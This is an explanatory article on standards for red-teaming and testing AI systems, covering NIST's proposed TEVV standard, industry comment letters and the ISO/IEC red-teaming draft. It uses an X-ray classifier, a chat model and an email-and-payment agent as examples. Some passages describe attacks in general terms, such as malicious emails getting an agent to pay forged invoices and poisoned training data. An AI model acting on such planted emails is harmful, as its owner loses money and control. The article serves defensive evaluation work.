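# Standards for red-teaming AI systems, and whether one standard can cover different kinds of AI

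## What red teaming is, and how many technologies "AI" covers

Red teaming is a structured, adversarial search for flaws in a system, harmful behaviour, or ways to misuse it. The red team usually works with the system's owner but acts as an opponent. Its members try to break in, mislead the system, or make it do things its makers meant to prevent, and they report what worked so that someone can fix the flaws. Soldiers and computer security specialists used the method long before AI developers did.

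Governments and standards bodies are trying to write standards for red-teaming AI and for testing AI in general. This is difficult because "AI" covers very different technologies. The definition of AI in United States law includes software that checks X-rays for pneumonia, a chat model that answers questions on any subject, and a program that reads its owner's mail and pays the bills. It is still unclear how much a single standard can help people test all three.

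### From war games to chat models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, kept these colours in the military simulations it ran for the United States government, with red representing the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red teams with the wider task of challenging their own side's assumptions before an enemy could exploit them.

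In computer security, red teaming dates from the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to attack classified systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still defines a red team in this sense, as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. Security specialists distinguish this from penetration testing, which is narrower. In a penetration test, authorised evaluators look for ways around the security features of a particular application, system or network (University at Albany, 2019).

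Few AI researchers knew the term "red teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise held until then. The term had also broadened. In Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves* (2023), it included any programme that lets users try prompts on a tool to see which ones produce bad answers. Majumdar and colleagues regard this as a loss. They say red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole plan, and that AI developers have reduced it to looking for faults in a finished model. They also report that the field has no agreement on what a red-teaming exercise should include or how to judge its results, which a standard would have to settle.

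### The order of October 2023

The attempt to fill this gap began on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws could be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, or risks of misuse. Biden gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines to enable AI developers to run such tests, and exempted AI that is part of a national security system.

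Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition was much wider than the security meaning. Under the order, red teams "most often" use adversarial methods, so an exercise without an attack could still qualify. The definition arguably covered penetration tests, automated scans and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), which security specialists treat as separate activities with separate methods. Geiger and Chopra warned agencies against treating them as the same thing.

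The definition covered an equally wide range of technologies. An "AI system" meant any software, hardware, application or tool that works wholly or partly by AI. Yet Biden asked for guidelines "especially" for the developers of dual-use foundation models. These models had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be usable in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. So the definition was broad enough to include a hospital's X-ray software, but the instruction was written with a few very large models in mind. Companies that built those models also had to report their red-teaming results to the government, so NIST's guidelines would have carried legal weight for them.

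President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but NIST kept working on AI testing. Its AI Safety Institute, which evaluated advanced AI, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a plan announced on 3 June 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. Its duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

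AI got its latest name on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" everywhere except in statutes (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new term keeps the old statutory definition, and some agencies use both terms on the same page, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Biden's order had used the same definition, which covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people.

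### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Red teaming is one way among several of finding out whether an AI system is good enough. NIST's collective name for them is TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. People often use the four words interchangeably, but NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a general standard on the subject, separates them:

- *Evaluation* is the broadest term. It means determining, by a clear and documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. An organisation that compares several vendors' software to find the best one for its needs is evaluating.
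- *Verification* is evaluation against a specification. A software company verifies an AI system when it checks that the system has the properties its client ordered.
- *Validation* is evaluation against an intended use. A buyer validates a system by checking that it meets the needs of the business, which is possible only if the evaluator knows who will use the system and for what.
- *Testing* is one method of evaluation. It means measuring defined characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, for example by counting how many inputs from a given dataset receive the standard answer.

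A product can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a hospital orders software for reading the chest X-rays of adults, and the software it receives matches that specification. The software may still be useless in the hospital's children's ward.

On these definitions, red teaming is a kind of evaluation, but much of it is not testing, although the 2023 order describes it that way. A test follows a procedure set in advance, which a second laboratory should be able to repeat. A red team changes its approach when one route is blocked, and two teams with the same brief may well find different flaws. NIST notes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses inside and outside the field.

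Red teaming can supply the material for a test. If a red team discovers 200 prompts that make a chat model misbehave, the developer can test every new version on the same 200. A version that handles them all correctly has probably lost its known faults, but the result is weak evidence about faults that nobody has found yet. A red team that finds nothing leaves a similar doubt, because the system may be sound or the team may have lacked skill, time or proper access. A standard for red teaming therefore has to cover effort as well as results, a problem that hardly arises for a test on a fixed dataset.

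### What a standard is

A standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, doing or measuring something. Its authority depends on who issues it.

A *voluntary consensus standard* is a standard whose text is agreed on by a committee of companies, researchers, public bodies and other interested parties. Nobody has to follow it unless a contract or law requires it. Two of the main publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42.

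An *agency guideline* is advice from a government body, usually issued after public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guideline on measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the other resources available to them. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

A *legal rule* comes from a legislature or a regulator, and breaking it can bring a penalty. Legal rules and standards can overlap. Lawmakers can accept conformity with a voluntary standard as evidence that a company has complied with the law, and Biden's reporting duty would have tied a legal obligation to an agency guideline.

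NIST's proposed TEVV standard shows how a draft moves from an agency to an international committee. NIST writes a preliminary text using public comments and gives it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the text as a new project and SC 42 accepts it, experts from the member countries redraft it over several rounds. The national standards bodies then vote, and ISO and IEC publish the text if enough of them approve. After handing over the text, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor. Because the procedure usually takes years, developers may have blocked particular attacks by the time a standard describing them appears, which is a reason to leave such descriptions out.

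Standards also differ in scope. A *general standard* (standards bodies say "horizontal") is meant to apply across sectors and types of AI system. ISO and IEC's draft standard for AI red teaming and NIST's proposal are both general. A *sector standard* ("vertical") covers one field of use, such as banking or medicine.

The most important distinction for red teaming is between process standards and performance criteria. A *process standard* requires an organisation to take certain steps and record them, such as naming the people on the red team, stating what access they had and writing down what they found. A *performance criterion* is a result the system must reach to pass, such as finding at least 95 of every 100 cases of pneumonia. An organisation can satisfy a process standard and still release a poor product. If its red team finds ten serious flaws, staff record them all and a manager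 signs a statement accepting the risk, the organisation may have completed every required step without fixing any of the flaws.

*Conformity assessment* is the formal check that something meets a standard. The maker can do it and sign a declaration, or an outside body can do it and issue a certificate. An assessor can check a process standard largely from documents and interviews, but checking a performance criterion requires measuring the system itself. The criterion also has to be precise enough that two competent assessors would reach the same verdict.

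### Three systems

Before deciding whether a criterion applies, a tester has to know whether they are examining a model or a system. A *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* is a model together with the software, tools, safeguards and people around it, as deployed. The same model can be part of hundreds of systems and be harmless in some but dangerous in others. Majumdar and colleagues therefore propose red teaming at two levels, the model and the system. System-level red teaming covers seven stages, from the initial decision to use AI to the system's retirement. NIST gives the example of an organisation that examines only the security of its model. That organisation has not measured the security of its system, because it has learned nothing about the infrastructure the model runs on.

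A red team also needs a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack or misuse the system, and with what access, resources and aim. For example, a threat model might describe a stranger who can email the system's owner, has an afternoon to spend and wants money. Testing for an employee who can alter the training data would require different work from the red team.

Later sections test the standards against three hypothetical but typical systems. The first is a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories; this one reports whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The second is a *general-purpose chat model*, which can be used for many tasks that its developer did not list in advance. The third is an *agent*, a system in which a model uses tools to pursue a goal; this one can read and send its owner's email and make payments from the owner's account.

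| | Pneumonia classifier | General-purpose chat model | Agent with mailbox and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Chest X-rays | Any text, and often images and files | The owner's instructions, plus whatever strangers put in an email or attachment |
| Range of outputs | "Pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", often with a score | Any text, including computer code | Actions: sending or deleting mail, moving money |
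| What counts as an error | A missed case or a false alarm | Depends on the request and the user: a falsehood, dangerous instructions, refusal of a harmless request | An action the owner did not want, or failure to finish the task |
| Who might attack | Few people: someone able to alter images or training data, perhaps for insurance fraud | Any user, through the wording of a prompt | Anyone who can send the owner an email |
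| Who is harmed | The patient | The user, or people who never used the model | The owner, the owner's contacts, sometimes the bank |
| Who can fix it | The manufacturer; in part the hospital, through its equipment and procedures | The developer; in part the companies that build products on the model | The model's developer, the agent's builder and the owner, who can withdraw permissions |

A regulator's performance criterion might require the classifier to find 95% of pneumonia cases and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of patients without pneumonia. If an assessor tests it on 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which show pneumonia, the classifier must flag at least 190 of those 200 and wrongly flag at most 80 of the other 800 to pass. These figures have a clear meaning because each patient either has pneumonia or does not, doctors can establish which by other means, and the 1,000 images can be a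 fair sample of the patients the hospital will see.

For the chat model, "95% correct" has no such meaning until somebody chooses the questions. Developers have no natural population of requests to sample from in advance, because people use the model for legal letters, homework, recipes and much else that its developer never thought of. A different selection of questions could therefore give a different score. Some questions also have no single correct answer. Stating the lethal dose of a common painkiller may be appropriate for a nurse but dangerous for someone in despair, and both may ask in the same words.

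The agent raises another difficulty, which is that its errors do not have to occur at random. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 malicious emails succeed in making it pay a stranger. In a classifier, an error rate of 0.3% would mean about three wrong results among 1,000 patients, and many hospitals would be delighted with it. But patients do not come back with a slightly different lung until the software gets them wrong, whereas an attacker can keep sending emails. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

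$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.003$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this comes to about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula underestimates the chance of success for an attacker who learns from failures and overestimates it for one who keeps repeating a blocked message. Even so, a percentage that would be excellent for the classifier could be unacceptable for an agent with access to a bank account.

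Criteria written for the other two systems don't transfer any better. A rule that the system must refuse to explain how to build a weapon makes sense for a chat model. The classifier would always pass because it cannot write a sentence, so the result would be worthless. The agent might refuse every question about weapons and still pay a forged invoice, which contains nothing that looks dangerous. "No payment without the owner's confirmation" is a clear and checkable rule for the agent, but it doesn't apply to a chat model without tools.

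Even a plain instruction to fix whatever the red team finds can be hard to follow. The classifier's manufacturer can usually make the fix alone. With the agent, the fault may lie in the model, in the software that gives the model access to payments, or in the permissions the owner granted, and different parties control these. NIST describes the same split in general terms, saying that a model's developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight.

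A process requirement avoids most of these problems. "State your threat model, give the red team the access it describes, record the attempts and the findings, and name the person responsible for repairs" makes sense for all three systems. But it leaves many choices to the organisation that follows it. The classifier's manufacturer could comply by spending a week on doctored images without checking whether the software works on a different scanner at another hospital, although a change of scanner is probably more likely to harm patients than an attacker is. The agent's builder could choose a threat model in which nobody sends malicious email. To rule out either choice, whoever writes the standard would have to know which kind of system the organisation is building.

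## NIST's proposed general standard for testing AI

In March 2025 NIST announced the pilot project AI Standards Zero Drafts. A *zero draft* is a thorough preliminary text for a standard, which NIST writes using public comments and then offers to a standards committee as the start of a new project. One of the pilot's two zero drafts is for a general standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency treats AI red teaming as a subset of TEVV, as Majumdar and colleagues note, so the standard would be relevant to red teaming too.

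NIST started the project because people who work on AI standards kept saying they needed standards quickly, before the technology moved on and organisations settled on incompatible rules. They also said they needed knowledge from many people who don't normally sit on standards committees, but a larger committee usually takes longer to agree. NIST's solution is to consult widely first, so that the committee begins with a detailed text.

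### From outline to committee

NIST first proposes topics and asks the public which to take up and what to include. For each topic it selects, it publishes an outline, collects comments, then publishes a full draft and revises it through further rounds. It offered four topics for the pilot and chose two, TEVV and the public documentation of AI models and datasets. The other two were a map of the terms for the parts of AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks.

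Once INCITS/AI has the TEVV draft, NIST will be an ordinary contributor. It does not expect to maintain the document, and it expects the text to change in committee. The committee may therefore remove text that a company persuaded NIST to include, and companies whose suggestions NIST rejected can raise them again.

Progress has been slow. NIST published its outline of the TEVV standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), in July 2025 and asked for comments by 12 September. In March 2026 it said its next step was to release full draft text (NIST, 2026). In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides from the same year, Jesse Dunietz reported that his group at NIST was working on that text. In May NIST assigned the draft to one of six task groups in its AI Consortium, which is made up of outside organisations that contribute to NIST's research. According to NIST's *AI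 Consortium FAQs*, the consortium expected to resume work in earnest in August.

The documentation draft, released in July 2026, was the first full text from the pilot, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). By early December 2026, well over a year after releasing the outline of the TEVV standard, NIST had apparently published nothing more of it. A good zero draft may still save the committee time, but the pilot is not yet far enough along to tell.

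NIST has drafted a separate report with a similar purpose, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments on it until 6 October. The report describes a four-stage method in which an organisation decides what it wants to know about an AI system, designs an assessment, carries it out and interprets the results. NIST intends the method for statistical models, language models, agents and other types of AI. Larry Marks, an adviser on risk and compliance, points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) that the report contains no list of tests that every AI system must pass. The outline doesn't contain such a list either.

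### The five clauses

Clause 1 of the planned standard would state its scope, which covers terms, concepts, processes and basic requirements that apply regardless of sector or type of AI system. Clause 2 would list the ISO documents the standard relies on. Clause 3 would define the four TEVV terms, along with *validity* (whether an evaluation measures what its users want to know) and *reliability* (whether repeating the evaluation gives the same result).

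In Clause 4, NIST would explain how the concepts relate, what each kind of evaluation requires and where it fails. Under the same clause, evaluators would have to document how they defined and measured each characteristic, what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are, how far the results generalise and why they preferred one objective to another. NIST wants these explanations to be longer than is usual in other fields, because readers could otherwise interpret the same result differently.

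Clause 5 covers the organisation that carries out or commissions the evaluation. The organisation would start from an objective, derive requirements from it, turn those into things evaluators can measure, and choose methods that fit the budget. It would also need independent assessors with adequate support, and a procedure for responding to their findings.

Turning an objective into a measurement can be the hardest of these steps. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction. An evaluator can break it into narrow metrics that a computer can check, perhaps the time a user takes to finish a task, or can keep it broad and survey users. The narrow metrics are easier to repeat but may miss much of what satisfies people. A survey may come closer to measuring satisfaction itself, but it costs more and gives less precise answers. Gaining reliability can therefore mean losing validity, and the outline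 gives no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

Specific methods would appear only in the appendices. Appendix 1 would contain worked examples, and Appendix 2 an admittedly incomplete list of methods with their strengths, weaknesses and required inputs. NIST keeps methods out of the main text because it considers the field to be developing too fast for anyone to standardise the technical details. But it acknowledges that supervised learning is an exception, since it is fairly mature and has well-established evaluation methods. *Supervised learning* means training a model on examples with known answers, which is the usual way to build an X-ray classifier. The argument for leaving methods out is therefore strong for chat models and agents but weak for the classifier. A standard that covers all of them can require only what makes sense for the least settled technology, so the classifier's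 manufacturer gets less specific guidance than current knowledge would allow.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

Engineers usually test a complicated product by breaking it into parts. In software, *unit testing* checks each part alone, and *integration testing* checks that the parts work together. This saves a lot of effort if a part's behaviour on its own is a good guide to its behaviour in the finished product. NIST identifies three levels of complexity at which AI weakens that assumption, and problems at each level carry over into the levels above it.

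The lowest level is the individual component. Evaluators cannot usefully divide a large model into smaller components, because they cannot trace a particular output to a part of the model they can understand. The training data is also indivisible in this sense, since it may contain too many items for anyone to review, or the developer may not have access to all of it. Evaluators can still run the model on many inputs and count the errors, but they cannot use knowledge of its inner workings to justify expecting the same behaviour on untested inputs.

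The middle level is the *technology stack*, the layers of software and services that make up a product. When a model behaves unpredictably, engineers who build on it cannot be sure what input their software will receive. Suppose an agent's payment program works whenever an invoice number arrives in the right format. A unit test will confirm this, but it won't show how often the model supplies the number of a forged invoice. The layers also tend to come from different companies, so there may be no single evaluator who understands the whole stack.

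The highest level covers interactions among components and between the system and people. In many AI systems, components influence one another in several directions rather than forming a neat stack. People also change their behaviour in response to the system. A radiologist who has come to trust the pneumonia classifier may look less carefully at images it marks as clear, so its misses do more harm than they did in the laboratory. For similar reasons, Majumdar and colleagues recommend that red teams go beyond automated tests of one prompt and one answer, since some behaviour appears only when different people use a system for a long time.

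These complications multiply the number of situations to test. An agent that can use ten tools and takes five actions has $10^5$, or 100,000, possible sequences of tools, before the evaluator considers what the emails contain. Nobody can test all of them, so evaluators have to sample, and their findings are probabilistic. For example, if an agent handles 300 randomly chosen emails without a mistake, its true error rate may not be zero. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be

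$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so the evaluator has fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Even this holds only for emails like those in the sample, and an attacker will try to write a different kind.

The argument gives a good reason to test whole systems, but it matters much more for some systems than others. The classifier's inner workings may be as obscure as the chat model's, but it gives only one of two answers, which evaluators can check against doctors' diagnoses. Testing by parts can also still be useful. If ordinary software around the agent blocks every payment the owner has not confirmed, engineers can test that software separately and learn something reliable about the agent, whatever the model does. NIST claims only that methods that divide a system into parts are often hard to apply to AI or need adapting.

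### The Frontier Model Forum's case for separate guidance

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit whose member companies develop frontier models, replied to NIST on 12 September 2025. Its main argument begins with the example of a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The classifier presents some of the difficulties NIST describes, because its results are probabilistic and nobody can prove mathematically that it always meets its specification. But its inputs and outputs are tightly limited and its risks are well understood, so the Forum considers it fairly easy to specify what evaluators should test.

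A general-purpose model is harder to test because its developer does not know in advance everything it can do, and so cannot list every capability and risk to test for. The Forum warns that some capabilities in biology and cybersecurity could lead to harm that is fast, widespread and irreversible. Developers of the most advanced models have responded with *frontier AI frameworks*, company policies for assessing and managing such risks. Tests for these risks often use much more elaborate threat models than tests of other types of AI. The Forum wants NIST to describe these practices in a separate appendix for advanced general-purpose AI, to supplement existing testing standards.

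The comparison with the classifier supports separating narrow models from general-purpose ones, but the Forum wants separate guidance for *advanced* general-purpose models and regards much of that guidance as less relevant to other general-purpose models. A less capable chat model also accepts almost any text and has uses that its developer never listed, so the case for treating advanced models separately depends mostly on how much harm they could do. That may be a good reason, but NIST would need a definition of "advanced", and the letter does not contain one.

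The Forum recommends its own technical reports as a source for the appendix, so its member companies would help write the expectations that customers and regulators later apply to them. But they have more experience with these tests than almost anyone else, and NIST could hardly write useful guidance without them.

Clearly distinguishing models from systems, as the Forum requested, would also help with narrower products. The outline uses both words but defines neither. A deployed system usually has safeguards that the bare model lacks, so the two may behave differently in the same test. If an agent's makers submit test results for the model alone, a buyer learns nothing about the agent's limit on payments.

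In its letter, the Forum also asks for guidance on *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what people can already do with other tools and sources, including those without AI. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the questions people could answer with a search engine and a textbook, which is roughly what uplift studies measure. The Forum wants tests in such fields to involve experts with laboratory experience, because AI researchers may not recognise a feasible route to misuse. It also asks whether the standard is for developers improving a product or for assessors deciding whether it conforms, since the two groups need different things from a test.

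### Requests from business groups and Hugging Face

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which lobbies for American business in general, wrote on the same day as the Forum. So did TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives whose members include leading AI developers. TechNet's longer letter contains all eight of the Chamber's requests, several in nearly the same words, so the two letters should probably not count as independent opinions.

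Both groups want red teaming moved from the appendix to the core of the standard, because testing a system as an adversary would can reveal flaws that ordinary tests miss. TechNet would make it a core step for high-risk systems. Both groups also want guidance on *purple teaming*, in which the red team works with the defenders to fix weaknesses and check the repairs during the same exercise. TechNet sees this as a way to prevent flaws from being documented in a report but never corrected.

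Several of their requests concern particular stages or types of AI:

- Agents should have a section of their own because they act without a person approving every step. TechNet suggests testing how they plan over long periods, how safely they use databases and other agents, and whether they keep to their objectives under attack.
- Developers should continue to monitor systems after release, when new weaknesses appear and performance can drift.
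- Buyers should be able to trace where a model and its training data came from. A thorough test is partly wasted if a supplier's poisoned dataset had already compromised the model.
- A common severity scale would help organisations to repair the worst flaws first. TechNet proposes adapting the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to rate flaws in software.
- NIST's diagram of concepts should separate efforts to confirm that a system meets its requirements from efforts to discover unknown flaws, so that evaluators notice when a plan includes only one of them.
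- The standard should use examples from each sector and from existing security guides, since people are more likely to adopt something that builds on their current tools.

TechNet alone asks for guidance on using AI to automate tests, and for a library of mathematically defined metrics. It argues that organisations often report only accuracy, which reveals little about fairness, robustness or privacy. It also argues that a shared library would let buyers compare vendors. Organisations would choose metrics from the library according to their circumstances, so it would not be a set of pass marks.

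In its letter, TechNet first praises NIST for not prescribing methods, then asks it to make one method a core step. The two positions are compatible if the duty applies only to high-risk systems, but NIST would then have to say which systems those are. It could hardly do that without mentioning what a system does and where people use it, and Clause 1 is supposed to avoid those distinctions. The companies behind both letters would benefit from a common vocabulary, which makes products easier to compare and sell, and from continuing to choose their own metrics.

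Hugging Face (2025), a company whose platform hosts more than two million public models, focuses more on the quality of the tests. It regards TEVV as one approach among several, alongside benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), open-ended exploration and studies of real-world effects. It asks NIST to adopt methods from psychology and the social sciences, where researchers have long measured abilities they cannot observe directly. For example, an evaluator might change multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones to see whether a model understands the subject or has only memorised a pattern.

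Hugging Face also warns about *contamination*, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data and raise its score. It cites analyses in which roughly 3% of benchmark questions appeared in public sources and performance dropped by 15% once researchers removed the contamination. Benchmarks also become *saturated* when most models get nearly everything right, so the scores no longer separate good models from better ones. Hugging Face wants regular checks for both problems and criteria for retiring old benchmarks.

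Some of its other requests would suit its own business. It recommends building on model cards, a widely used format for describing models, and trying out the framework on its platform. It also asks for shared tools and advice for organisations with small budgets, which would help many people who publish models on the platform. But its request for "accepted thresholds" for reliability and validity comes closer to a minimum standard for the tests themselves than anything in the other three letters.

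### The outline applied to two products

The outline does not oblige anyone to do anything, and the finished standard would be voluntary. It is also unclear how much a company would have to do before it could claim to conform, because NIST promises "fundamental requirements" in Clause 1 but describes most of Clause 5 as guidance. On the strictest reading, in which every recommendation becomes a requirement, the makers of the X-ray classifier and the chat model would have to take roughly these steps:

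| Step | X-ray classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives with interested parties | Ask hospitals, radiologists and patients what the software should achieve, for which patients | Consult customers, users and safety specialists, then decide which of the many uses to cover |
| Turn objectives into measurements | Count missed cases and false alarms | Choose substitutes for "helpful" and "safe", such as graders' ratings, and explain what they omit |
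| Select methods and cases | Collect X-rays that represent the intended patients | Choose question sets, user studies or red teaming, and justify the choice of prompts |
| Consider the whole system | Include the scanner, the display and the doctor's response | Include filters, connected tools and long conversations |
| Provide resources and independence | Fund assessors who can report bad results freely | Do the same for a much larger range of tests |
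| Report the limits | Name the age groups, hospitals and scanners missing from the sample | Name the languages, uses and attacks that nobody tested |
| Respond and repeat | Repair faults, and test again when scanners or patients change | Repair faults, and test again when the model or its uses change |

Every step makes sense for both products, and a manufacturer that followed them carefully would probably find problems it would otherwise miss. But the table doesn't specify a minimum number of X-rays, a maximum error rate or any required attacks.

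Suppose two manufacturers offer a hospital classifiers that detect pneumonia in X-rays. The first tested its product on 1,000 X-rays from ten hospitals that supplied none of its training data, and reports that it found 93% of pneumonia cases. The second used 1,000 new X-rays from the hospital that supplied all its training data, and reports 97%. Both consulted doctors, recorded their methods and disclosed where the images came from, so both could conform to the proposed standard. A buyer who looked only at conformity and the score would choose the second product, although the first manufacturer has much better evidence of how its software will perform at other hospitals.

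A buyer therefore could not tell from conformity alone which test was good. The supporting documents might show this, because the second manufacturer would have to state how far its results generalise, and a careful buyer could see that they came from one hospital. Without a standard, the buyer might have received only the 97% figure. The same documents would be less useful to a chat model's customer. Two developers could each give sensible reasons for choosing different questions, and possibly neither set would resemble the customer's work. The customer would then have to validate the system on their own tasks.

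Marks suggests asking four things before relying on an evaluation: what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they did not test. Clause 4 would give buyers most of the answers. But in his experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk.

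Adding a pass mark would not necessarily solve this. Marks reports that NIST warns in the TEVV-Athlon draft about *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people target it. A chat model's developer could train for the required questions and improve the score without improving the model's other answers. The problem is smaller for the classifier, as long as the assessor keeps the test images secret and the images represent the hospital's patients.

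An outside evaluator who examines results as well as procedures might give buyers more help. Kim, Kuehnert and Lai (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observe that few existing resources cover both how a system is built and the outcomes it produces. They designed a framework to cover both, applied it to a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the framework was usable in both organisations and could uncover problems specific to each system. Two cases and six interviews are not much evidence, and neither tool had as open-ended a use as a chat model. But the trial suggests that one general procedure can work for different kinds of AI if the evaluator adapts the tests to each system and does not let its maker alone choose them.

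## The international draft standard for AI red teaming

ISO and IEC are preparing a general standard on red teaming alone, with the working name ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. It is Part 7 of a series on testing AI. "TS" stands for technical specification, a document that ISO and IEC publish when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard. Like NIST's planned TEVV standard, Part 7 is supposed to apply to every type of AI. It is further along in the international procedure than the NIST standard because SC 42 has already accepted it as a project.

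### What is public

The draft itself is unpublished. The public can read only a short statement of its scope, in which ISO/IEC (2025) promised "technology-agnostic guidance" for "all types of AI systems". Part 7 is due to contain:

- definitions of red-teaming terms as they apply to AI
- advice on identifying risks, objectives and attack vectors (the routes an attacker could take), and on when red teaming is applicable
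- methods for planning and carrying out the work, aligned "as appropriate" with an existing series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119
- procedures for recording and reporting findings
- recommendations for fitting red teaming into the life cycle of a system

Nobody outside the committee can tell from this list which attacks the draft describes, what skills a red team should have, or whether agents get special treatment. The statement also mentions guidance and recommendations but no requirements, whereas the scopes of Parts 2 and 8 do mention requirements. If the final text of Part 7 contains only guidance, a company could follow only part of it without breaching the standard.

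According to public catalogues, the project has been at stage 20.00 since 15 April 2025, which means that SC 42 has registered it in its work programme. The experts still have to agree on a draft, and the national standards bodies have to vote on it. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists the work under a joint group of SC 42 and SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering.

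Jeon Jong Hong of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) in South Korea edits Part 7. ETRI says work began in March 2025 and should finish in December 2027. Jeon also co-edited Part 2, which took more than five years. At that pace Part 7 would appear in 2030, though the work may go faster because the group can build on what it has already agreed.

A GitHub account with the same username as Jeon's email address also hosts a long, unofficial guideline on AI red teaming. Its *Executive Summary* refers to annexes of Part 7, so a working draft evidently exists. But the guideline is a separate document, not the text of the standard.

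### The software-testing process behind it

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a series of standards for testing any kind of software. Its second part describes test processes at three levels. At the organisational level, a company sets rules for all its testing, for example that every product able to spend money must undergo red teaming before release. At the management level, someone plans and supervises the tests of one product. At the dynamic level, testers run the software and record what happens. The third part describes the documents that testing at each level should produce, such as test plans and status reports.

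Part 2 of the 42119 series explains how to apply the 29119 standards to AI. It went on sale in November 2025 for 159 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is firmer about the process than the public scope of Part 7. Testers of AI systems "shall" follow the 29119 processes and "shall" document their work as 29119 prescribes (ISO/IEC, 2025). In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

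The core of the process is *risk-based testing*. The team lists what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how serious each event is. It combines the two estimates into a level of exposure, ranks the risks and chooses a treatment for each. For the agent with access to a mailbox and payments, "pays a forged invoice" would rank far above "sends a clumsily worded reply", so it would get most of the testing. Instead of testing for a risk, an organisation may accept it, transfer it to somebody else or prepare a contingency plan.

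For the X-ray classifier, this ranking could put a change of scanner above any attack, so the most urgent test would not require an adversary. A red-teaming standard alone might not lead the manufacturer to that conclusion, which is a good reason to publish the standard as part of a series.

Part 2 also deals with the problem, which NIST raised, that evaluators can't usefully take a large model apart. It keeps unit testing for the ordinary code beneath the model and integration testing for the connections between components. Between them it adds two levels, data quality testing and model testing, with the whole model as the thing under test. ETRI lists some of the specialised tests:

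- *Bias testing* looks for unfair results for particular groups.
- *Adversarial testing* uses inputs that someone has deliberately altered to deceive the model.
- *Drift testing* checks whether performance declines after release as the incoming data changes.

All three suit the X-ray classifier well, probably because of Part 2's origins. ETRI says it grew partly out of two projects on evaluating AI in medical devices. Part 2 defines 46 terms, including "classification model", "ground truth" (roughly, the correct answer attached to an example) and "concept drift", but not "prompt" or "agent". It is fair to say that the processes apply to any AI system, but Part 2 gives more detail for systems like the classifier.

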